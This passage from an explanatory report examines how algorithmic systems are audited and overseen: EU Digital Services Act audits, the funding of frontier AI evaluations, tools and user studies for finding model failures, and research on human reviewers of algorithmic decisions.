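Companies similarly choose and pay their own auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 37 requires a yearly outside audit of every online platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act calls these auditors independent and forbids fees that depend on the result, but a company can replace an auditor it dislikes.

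Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Many companies, including Google, kept the same auditor for the second round, and only X and the shopping site AliExpress switched.

Auditors give an opinion on each of a platform's obligations and usually an overall opinion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted the results of both rounds of audits.

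| | Published in 2024 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 16 | 19 |
| Obligations rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations rated negative | 11% | 6% |

These auditors did report failures by their clients. In 2025, the duty platforms most often failed to meet was promptly telling people who reported content what the platform had decided and how they could challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43% of the reports.

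The overall opinions are less informative, because a platform can meet nearly all its obligations and still get a negative one. Auditors also treated similar situations differently. X's auditor gave no negative opinion on any single obligation, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of open investigations by the European Commission, which enforces the Act. Facebook and Instagram also faced many investigations, but their auditor issued no overall opinion.

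The apparent improvement between the two rounds is also hard to interpret. KPMG, which counted the judgements, is one of the auditors, and four platforms were new to the second round. The percentages exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, so the record looks better if an auditor withholds an opinion that would have been negative. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any platform, but its auditor judged whole articles of the law at once, and KPMG counted each judgement once for every obligation in the article.

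### Opinions that auditors withheld

The Act's most ambitious provisions require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights. There is no agreed standard for meeting these duties. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether the paperwork existed and whether each risk had a matching countermeasure. For example, platforms must carry out an extra assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but none of those three said that a particular feature should have had an assessment.

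Auditors also withheld opinions on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. An industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised them to do so in many cases, arguing that the Commission might have evidence the auditors had not seen. Albert suspects the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. As a result, the public got no audit opinion in the first round on how AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok handled systemic risks.

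FTI Consulting, which is not bound by that advice, audited X and was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, advertising and moderation contributed to such risks. X also told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but never produced that assessment. X declined to act on FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation. It then hired BDO, which withheld its opinion on the obligations under investigation.

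Albert thinks X replaced a critical auditor with one it could expect to stay silent. The sequence of events fits that reading but does not prove X's motive, and some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors from time to time. Pornhub, by contrast, kept FTI for the next round after FTI found that it was failing to protect minors. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) says that FTI reached the same conclusion in the reports released around the start of December 2026. Pornhub had ignored FTI's advice and again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that doing so would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument.

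Some companies had not published their 2026 documents by the start of December, so nobody can yet compare the third round's totals with earlier ones. The third round's criteria are somewhat firmer. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now measure themselves against those guidelines. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* adds that the third round covers a code of conduct on disinformation for platforms that have signed it.

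The Act has no equivalent of Gujarat's routine repeat checks, so nobody can say how many of the positive opinions are wrong. The negative opinions show that these auditors are more candid than Gujarat's were under the old rules, at least about specific duties that are easy to check, but they are little evidence of how candid auditors are when a duty is vague and the client would strongly object.

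In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines under the Digital Services Act (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will therefore need yearly audits of whether ChatGPT complies with the Act, which is a narrower question than whether the underlying model is safe.

### Who tests general-purpose models, and who pays

When developers release a leading model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model and its tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. About 166 were external, many of them run by the same few organisations, which appear in several developers' cards.

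Outside evaluators get their money from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders, and this funding is more concentrated than chance would explain. Some evaluators receive funding from developers whose models they help evaluate. Philanthropic or government money avoids that conflict, but if a few funders support most of the field, their priorities can determine which risks evaluators study.

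The 68% covers only the testing that developers chose to cite. It leaves out critical university studies that no developer mentioned and internal tests that companies never reported, of which there may be many. It also counts a quick automated benchmark the same as weeks of expert investigation. Developers should test their own models heavily before release, so a high internal share is not a fault in itself. It is a concern because readers of a system card mostly have to take the developer's word for the results.

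There are also few outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues list METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the few specialised private ones, alongside government bodies in the United States and Britain. They note that many of these evaluators focus on particular risks. Assigning them at random, as in Gujarat, would be difficult with so few, because an expert in biological weapons can't just take over a cybersecurity audit. Losing one large client could also hurt an evaluator much more than losing one textile plant would hurt an engineering firm.

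*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their own work. These cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside because of a conflict of interest. Such conditions help most when every evaluator insists on them, because otherwise a developer can look for one that doesn't.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) goes further and proposes something close to Gujarat's central pool. A separately governed fund would collect the money and pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of work. The fund's administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward favourable ones. The administrator could also select other evaluators to do a further independent evaluation, which would serve some of the same purpose as the repeat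 checks.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. Brundage and colleagues describe outside assessment of frontier models as voluntary, with few developers taking part. As long as that is so, a developer can refuse an evaluator access to its next model, even if a central fund pays the evaluator. Gujarat's factories did not have this option, because they had to admit whichever auditor the researchers assigned.

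## How people search for failures, and what they miss

An independent auditor with good access and a fair fee still has to think of the right thing to test. Twitter's staff had full access to their cropping software, but they did not check how it treated people with white hair.

Auditors without a fixed checklist guess where a system might fail, try some inputs there and decide whether the results show a real pattern. They may never think of the right guess, test a guess only on examples likely to support it, or mistake a few striking results for a pattern. Researchers have built tools to help with this search, but many users in their studies still reached the wrong conclusion.

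### Where the guesses come from

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, watched 23 members of the public look for harmful bias. Each participant spent about an hour searching Google Images while thinking aloud. The participants then had two weeks to report possible problems they found anywhere online. They submitted 160 reports, 74 from ordinary browsing and 86 from deliberate searching. Some later met in small groups to discuss the reports.

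Most participants got search ideas from their own lives, people they knew, or the news and films. One, who was plus-size, noticed the lack of larger people in the results for "group of people". Another searched for "gamer" after talking with a partner about how few women were in gaming. Participants also got ideas from the website. When one began typing "nagging", Google suggested adding "wife".

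People who search this way are good at finding problems close to their own experience, so what a group misses depends partly on who is in it. DeVos and colleagues tried hard to recruit a varied group, but nobody who volunteered identified as very conservative, and only half as many men as women took part, although the researchers invited every man who applied. The researchers may also have influenced the search by starting with examples such as "librarian" and "wedding", which they had chosen because the results looked biased. They acknowledge that this might explain why so many participants then looked for stereotypes.

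### Deciding whether a pattern is real

Participants who ran the same search often disagreed about the results. After searching for "beautiful woman", one participant decided that every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. Google may have shown them different pictures, but they also applied different standards. Seeing one or two people from a minority group convinced some participants that the results were diverse and others that they were skewed. One participant thought it would be fair if a search for "professor" showed mostly white men, provided most professors are white men. Running more searches would not settle disagreements about which standard to use.

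Some participants searched for a term because they expected bias, and concluded that they had been right despite finding little evidence of it. DeVos and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Others checked their impressions by comparing results. One searched for "good neighborhood" and then "bad neighborhood" to see how the pictures differed, a rough version of a paired test.

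It was also hard to tell what had caused a result. Only 84 of the 160 reports contained any sign that an algorithm was involved. One group discussing a report about YouTube's recommendations wanted to know the user's age, sex and search history before deciding whether the site was biased.

People may search less carefully when a system seems competent. In a workshop run by Rezk (2026), participants audited software that ranks search results. One version used a neural network and gave more convincing results. Participants came to trust it, examined it less critically and failed to notice manipulations. If the same happens elsewhere, people will find it harder to spot a system's remaining faults as the system improves.

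### Tools that explain a model's output

Some tools try to show an auditor why a model gave a particular answer. They might reveal that the model relies on a false cue, something that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data. For example, a model might identify arthritis in X-rays partly from a tag that one hospital puts on its images.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested such tools on deliberately faulty models. One model estimated the age of children's bones from X-rays of their hands. The researchers had pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty, so the model learned to associate the tag with that group. Other models learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background. The researchers classed a model as faulty if adding the cue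 to an image made the model switch to the associated answer more than 85% of the time, and as sound if none of the cues did so more than 10% of the time.

They tried three kinds of explanation:

- Heatmaps mark the parts of an image that most affected the answer.
- Concept scores measure how much a feature named by the user, such as stripes, matters to the model.
- Influence rankings list the training images that most affected the answer.

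Heatmaps and concept scores usually revealed a tag or stripes when the researchers knew the cue and tested images containing it, but were less reliable at revealing blur. An auditor who does not know about the tag may only look at images without one, and the explanations gave no reliable sign of a problem on those images.

Heatmaps also produced false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. With photos of dogs and one simple type of heatmap, the faulty model scored 0.71 and the sound model 0.76, so an auditor who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the model relied on it.

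The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge models that identify dog breeds. They warned a randomly chosen group about possible false cues. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend using the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
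|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations became less confident in the faulty model, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject it. People who saw influence rankings gave the sound and faulty models the same rating.

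*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a more hopeful reply to *Post hoc Explanations*, proposes a different way to measure what explanations reveal and argues that some may be effective for detecting unknown false cues. Both papers could be right, since an explanation may contain evidence of a fault that a person looking at it doesn't recognise. For now, the user study supports using these tools to check suspected faults more than to find new ones. It covered only image models, so it offers little evidence about how well auditors can use newer tools for language models.

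### Tools that group a model's errors

Another kind of tool sorts a model's mistakes into groups of similar examples. An auditor who sees a group of photos in which a model failed to detect a train might notice that they were all taken at night. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's guesses from such groups were correct.

Researchers trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photos and ran two grouping tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, on photos of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photos and described the kind of photo the model had trouble with. Some groups came from the tools and others were random samples of the model's errors, but the students did not know which were which.

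The researchers then found new photos matching each description and ran the model on them. They counted a guess as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photos of that object in general. They found enough photos to check 136 of the 180 guesses.

| Source of the photos | Guesses that were correct |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
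| Domino | 73% |

Domino clearly helped, but the difference between PlaneSpot and random errors could have been due to chance. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the guesses were wrong. A developer who acted on a wrong guess might spend months collecting photos of something the model already handled well.

The students could not have spotted their wrong guesses by studying the groups more closely. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted a student's description, the guess was correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all guesses based on the two tools. This is probably because of how the tools choose photos. Suppose a model misses 20% of airplanes, whether or not the photo is foggy. Out of 100 foggy photos of airplanes, it will miss about 20. If a tool puts those 20 misses in one group, an auditor will see only foggy photos in which the model failed, and may conclude that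 fog is the cause. The auditor could correct this mistake by looking at the 80 foggy photos in which the model found the airplane, but the tool leaves most of them out.

Johnson and colleagues therefore suggest that future tools should show users examples that contradict their guesses. Auditors can do much the same without a new tool by testing every guess on fresh cases, including cases where they expect the system to succeed.

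The students also interpreted the same photos differently. Three students saw each group of photos, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups the tools produced. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. An organisation that asks one person to interpret a tool's output will therefore get only one of several plausible guesses.

### What ordinary users add

Experts test for the problems that occur to them. People who use a system every day may notice other problems, because they know what its output means in their own community. Twitter users, for example, posted the cropped photos that prompted the company's review.

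A single user normally sees only a tiny part of what a system does. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built a tool called IndieLabel to get around this. They tried it on Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is and is widely used in content moderation, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. A participant rates a small number of comments. The tool combines those ratings with other people's ratings from Perspective's training data to predict how the participant would rate thousands more. It then shows the topics where the participant's ratings and Perspective's scores probably differ most, so the participant can investigate them and write a report.

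Seventeen people without technical training used IndieLabel and found problems that earlier formal audits had found, along with others that had received little attention. For example, Perspective gave low scores to veiled forms of hate that reinforce stigma, and it flagged slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed. Someone who doesn't know that a group uses a word affectionately would have little reason to test it.

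IndieLabel may predict poorly for people with unusual views because its predictions depend on other people's ratings. A participant's disagreement with Perspective doesn't prove that Perspective is wrong, because people disagree about what is toxic. The participants' reports are best treated as leads for a larger test.

Ordinary users have also audited generative AI. For *WeAudit* (2025), 45 users spent three weeks looking for harmful or biased pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), the users found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and people who work on AI in industry considered their reports useful. Several researchers worked on both studies, so this assessment is not independent.

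Users are much less likely to find problems that appear only in comparisons between many people. No patient could have seen that the commercial health score understated how sick Black patients were, because each patient had at most one score. Even their doctors would have needed thousands of records to see it. Google Images suits user audits unusually well because it displays many results side by side, whereas a rejected job applicant sees only their own result.

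### Adding more reviewers

How much it helps to hire more reviewers depends on whether they miss the same flaws. Suppose five reviewers each find 30% of a system's flaws, and whether one finds a flaw has no bearing on whether another does. The chance that all five miss a given flaw is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so together they find about 83% of the flaws.

Now suppose that 40% of the flaws are invisible to all of these reviewers, perhaps because none of them speaks the language in which those flaws appear. Each reviewer finds any given visible flaw half the time. The individual hit rate is still 30%, since half of 60% is 30%, but the team does much worse. If *v* is the share of flaws that are visible, *q* is the chance that one reviewer finds a visible flaw, and *k* is the number of reviewers, then

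share found = *v* × [1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*]

With *v* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.5, five reviewers find 58% of the flaws and ten find just under 60%. Adding more reviewers like these can't raise the share above 60%.

The organisation would do better to replace one of the five with someone who has different blind spots. Suppose this person finds half of the flaws that the others can't see and none of the flaws that they can. The new person finds only 20% of all flaws, fewer than anyone else, but the team's total rises from 58% to 76%.

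Comparing reviewers' findings may not reveal a shared blind spot. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Auditors could estimate the number of flaws in a similar way, using how many flaws two reviewers both find. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and two reviewers with the same blind spot each find 30, including 15 that both find. The estimated total is 30 × 30 ÷ 15, or 60 flaws. Together the reviewers have found 45 different flaws, so they would think they had found three quarters of the total when they had found fewer than half.

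These figures are invented, and real reviewers' blind spots overlap only partly. None of the user studies compared a mixed team with a larger team of similar people, but participants' guesses depended heavily on their background, which suggests that shared blind spots are common. Twitter's contest for outsiders also suggests this. Once a team has a few reviewers of one kind, adding someone with a different language, profession or experience of the system will probably help more than adding another similar reviewer.

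### AI helpers for human auditors

Even a large and varied team can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs that a general-purpose model accepts. One response is to automate the whole audit, and another is to give human auditors AI assistants. Park and colleagues tested the second approach in a September 2026 study. They asked 71 university students, most with no auditing experience, to look for failures in a shopping assistant. Failures included unsafe recommendations, invented product details and ignoring a customer's budget.

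Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three AI helpers, and about half had the helpers first. One helper suggested messages to send to the shopping assistant. When a conversation ended, another pointed out possible failures, and a third drafted a report. The students could change or reject anything the helpers produced.

On average, 4.0% of a student's test messages produced a failure without the helpers, and 14.2% did with them. Thirty students did better with the helpers, six did worse, and the other 35 found no failures in either session.

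Individual students also tried a wider range of approaches with help, averaging 3.3 compared with 2.5 without it. As a group, though, they had already tried every type of approach and tested for every type of failure without help. The suggestions mostly led more students to try what a few had already tried, which would matter more to a company with two auditors than to one with 71.

Students who had run out of ideas found the suggestions useful. Six others said the suggestions limited their thinking, and one said that seeing examples early "might have constrained my thought process". If thousands of auditors got suggestions from the same source, their searches could become more alike, and adding auditors would then achieve less.

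When judging the results, the students often left the helpers' work unchanged. The helper that looked for failures flagged 275 of the 310 exchanges in the assisted sessions. For 96% of those, the student recorded the same type of failure as the helper, and for 81% the same level of severity. Students submitted 150 of the 160 draft reports without changing a word. One student said of working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

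This resembles automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. But nobody independently checked whether the helper's flags were right, so this can't be confirmed. The students also did not accept every flag, since they counted only 51 of the 310 test messages as successful, far fewer than the helper had flagged.

The main result is also uncertain because no one independently checked the students' judgments. Students decided for themselves whether a message had succeeded, and in the assisted sessions they did so after seeing the helper's opinion. They rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical severity with help and 14% without. The rise from 4.0% to 14.2% could therefore reflect better tests, students being readier to call something a failure, or both. Park and colleagues suggest that future studies have experts judge the conversations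 without knowing which session each came from.

The researchers also showed the students' findings to four people who evaluate AI systems in online retail. These evaluators wanted to know what the students had tested and whether they could rerun a successful test after a repair. They also had questions about the helpers, such as whether their suggestions were up to date. Some worried that a model used to audit another model might share its blind spots. This study carried that risk because the helpers and the shopping assistant all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. Using helpers from another developer might reduce the risk, and auditors could also write down their own ideas before seeing any suggestions.

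## People reviewing algorithmic decisions one at a time

Many organisations have people check an algorithm's decisions one at a time and change the wrong ones before they take effect. Policymakers call such a person a human in the loop. The bank's loan officers, who must review every refusal, are one example. Their job differs from that of the students who tested a shopping assistant, who were looking for faults in a whole system.

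A reviewer can catch mistakes that an audit would probably miss, such as a missing zero in one applicant's income. But it is hard to see a pattern in a single case. For example, the hiring tool that selected 30% of white applicants and 24% of Black applicants rejected most people in both groups, so a recruiter who looks at one rejected Black applicant will usually find a plausible reason for the rejection. The recruiter would see the gap only by adding up the results for each group.

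Gradual change is just as hard to notice. Suppose a loan tool wrongly refuses 5% of sound applicants in January and 8% in December. At a branch with 20 sound applicants a day, wrong refusals would rise from an average of 1 a day to 1.6. An officer could easily miss that increase, but an auditor comparing a year of records from every branch would notice it.

### When review reduces errors

A reviewer who overturns decisions removes some errors and adds others. Let *e* be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong. The reviewer's hit rate, *h*, is the share of those wrong decisions that they overturn, and their false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of right decisions that they overturn. If every decision is a yes or a no, and the reviewer reverses every decision they flag, errors fall only if

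*e* × *h*  >  (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong ones and overturns 5% of the right ones.

| | Before review | Reversed by the reviewer | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Right decisions | 9,500 | 475 | 475 |
| Total | 10,000 | 675 | 775 |

The review raises the number of errors from 500 to 775. The reviewer is eight times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, but there are far more right decisions to overturn. To break even, the reviewer would have to correct 95% of the wrong decisions, or overturn only about 2% of the right ones. If the system were worse and got 3,000 decisions wrong, the same reviewer would cut the errors to 2,150. This reviewer reduces errors only when the system is wrong more than 11% of the time, so a review process that was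 useful when an organisation bought a tool can become harmful as the tool improves.

An organisation can change the result by having a second person review each flagged decision instead of reversing it at once. Of the 675 flagged decisions, 200 are wrong, or about 30%, which is a much higher share than the first reviewer faced. If the second reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong decisions and only 10% of the right ones, there are about 388 errors in total after the review.

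The formula weights all errors equally. A child-protection agency may accept many unnecessary visits to avoid missing one child in danger, so it would have to weight the two kinds of error differently.

Reviewers can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias lowers the hit rate because people accept wrong recommendations. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a tool's advice after seeing that it can be wrong, raises the false alarm rate. An auditor can't tell which is happening from the number of overrides alone. The bank's officers overturned 2 refusals in 1,000, which would be fine if only two were wrong but alarming if 100 were.

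### Risk scores in the laboratory and in court

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again if released beforehand. Some also saw a computer's risk score. Participants had a financial incentive to give their true predictions.

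Participants who saw the score still made less accurate predictions than the score alone. They also could not tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were, which a reviewer has to judge when deciding whether to override the score. Seeing the score led them to raise their predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes a later experiment with a similar result. When the score was higher than a participant's first guess, it raised the participant's prediction more if the defendant was Black. Yet the algorithm on its own had larger racial disparities in its errors than any arrangement that included people, even though the people were told the defendants' race and the algorithm did not have it as an input.

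Studies that use online workers instead of judges ask them to predict what will happen, without making decisions that affect anyone. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) warns that findings from such studies may not carry over to experts making real decisions.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) reports an experiment in a working court in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a score meant to inform decisions about releasing people before trial, and in the rest the judge decided without it. In the early data, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how defendants behaved afterwards. A judge who mostly ignores a score will pass on few of its mistakes but will also gain little from it.

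It is also harder to say what counts as an error in real courts. *Triage Score* (2026), which analyses a second randomised trial of the same assessment in Utah, points out that defendants may stay in jail for reasons unrelated to the decision under study, such as breaking the terms of an earlier release or needing a psychiatric evaluation.

### Reviewers who knew the advice was biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI tool from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The Centre announced its full report in January 2025.

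The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, and to decide how much of a loan to repay. They then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, who each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed. A third of the professionals had no AI advice, a third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that took both into account and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

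Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. That preference disappeared with the fair model and reversed with the generic model. The generic model also shifted their choices against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when a model's overall grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one. Most would have earned more by always following the models' advice.

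Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Their results show some of both, since the professionals rejected much useful advice but the discriminatory advice still changed whom they chose. This is a problem for any rule that treats frequent overrides as proof of careful review, because these professionals often overrode the generic model and its bias still affected their choices. In interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

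### Hiring advice with a racial preference

In a 2025 experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men had equally good résumés. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. Each participant first chose without advice, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations from a simulated AI, in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked résumés.

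Because participants chose three people, they had to favour one group or the other. The table shows how often the advice and the participants favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations | Advice favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
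| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the bias was moderate, the participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the advice. When it was severe, they resisted the advice only slightly. In some conditions, participants who rated the advice as poor still changed their choices.

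The study's design helps explain why participants followed the advice so closely. They had only four minutes per job, and because the four main candidates were equally qualified, nothing in the résumés contradicted the advice. The tool in effect broke ties, always in the same direction. A manager checking any one shortlist would have found three qualified people and no reason to object.

The participants were online volunteers, not recruiters, and no real candidate's job depended on their decisions. Recruiters who had more time and saw candidates who differed from one another might resist the algorithm more. But the researchers cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. Many employers therefore rely on human review as a safeguard.

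One proposed remedy, having reviewers first take a test of unconscious bias, has weaker support than the publicity suggests. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. In the study's paper, this drop was a trend, and none of the direct comparisons between the groups was statistically significant.

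### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

Differences here are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better.

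Two tasks from one experiment show the difference. Both used the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photos | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks, so the results differed because of how often reviewers corrected its errors and how often they overrode its right answers. With the birds, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points out of a possible 27, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. With the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

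This is a problem for human review as a safeguard, since organisations often adopt a tool because it outperforms their staff. Showing reviewers the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

These averages combine results that vary widely, and they measure overall performance, usually accuracy. A person and an AI together could score below the AI alone and still prevent a few disastrous mistakes, because so few cases barely change an average.

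### Child-welfare staff who rejected wrong scores

The best evidence for human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have been given a score from 1 to 20 that predicts the risk to the children. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home is high enough, the system labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

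Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the software had been miscalculating some inputs, often recording them as zero, so staff had unknowingly seen wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. They analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

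The tool influenced the staff's decisions. After the launch, they investigated 71% of cases that qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58% of cases that would have qualified before it. But they were also good at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. They investigated cases that deserved the mandatory label about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when the label appeared.

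Later events suggest that these were good decisions and not just agreement with the corrected score. After visiting the families in that middle range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had the label by mistake, a fairly small difference.

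De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test what made the staff succeed, because they were analysing past records. Their discussions with the county point to several advantages that most participants in the experiments lacked:

- Staff heard the caller's account, which was not part of the score.
- They could look up the original records, which were correct even when the software had misread them.
- They had been trained to make these decisions before the tool existed.
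- They had the authority to disagree, although closing a mandatory case took a supervisor's approval.

The independent information was probably the most important factor. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the professionals the same facts about applicants that the AI had. The professionals could weigh those facts differently, but they had no way to discover that one was wrong. In Allegheny County, the fault was in data that staff could check elsewhere. The same staff might have done much worse if the records themselves had been wrong, or if the model had learned a bias that they shared.

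The supervisor's approval also resembles the second look in the earlier calculation, although it applied in only one direction. The advantage of experience may not last, because people hired after the tool arrived may never learn to judge a case without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that new staff might need separate training to do so.

### Laws that require a human

Many governments consider an algorithm acceptable if a person reviews its decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, as the EU's data protection law does, and 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion. The other seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined it precisely.

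Green argues that most evidence shows people can't do what these policies ask of them. Some defer too much to the algorithm. Police in London, for example, judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Others depart from the algorithm's advice in harmful ways. American judges, for example, override recommendations to release defendants, and do so more often when the defendant is Black.

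Green also concludes from this that a rule requiring human review can make matters worse by legitimising a bad system. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica had investigated, was inaccurate and biased. But it allowed judges to use the score in sentencing because they could depart from it, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it has to be good enough to do so.

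Human review also gives an organisation someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation rather than the software. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

One reply to Green is that much of the evidence comes from people doing unfamiliar tasks online, and the Allegheny staff show that trained reviewers with their own information can catch serious faults. Another is that removing people would leave nobody to notice the next software glitch. A third is that someone refused a benefit may reasonably want a person to hear about circumstances that no form covered, even if that barely changes the error rate.

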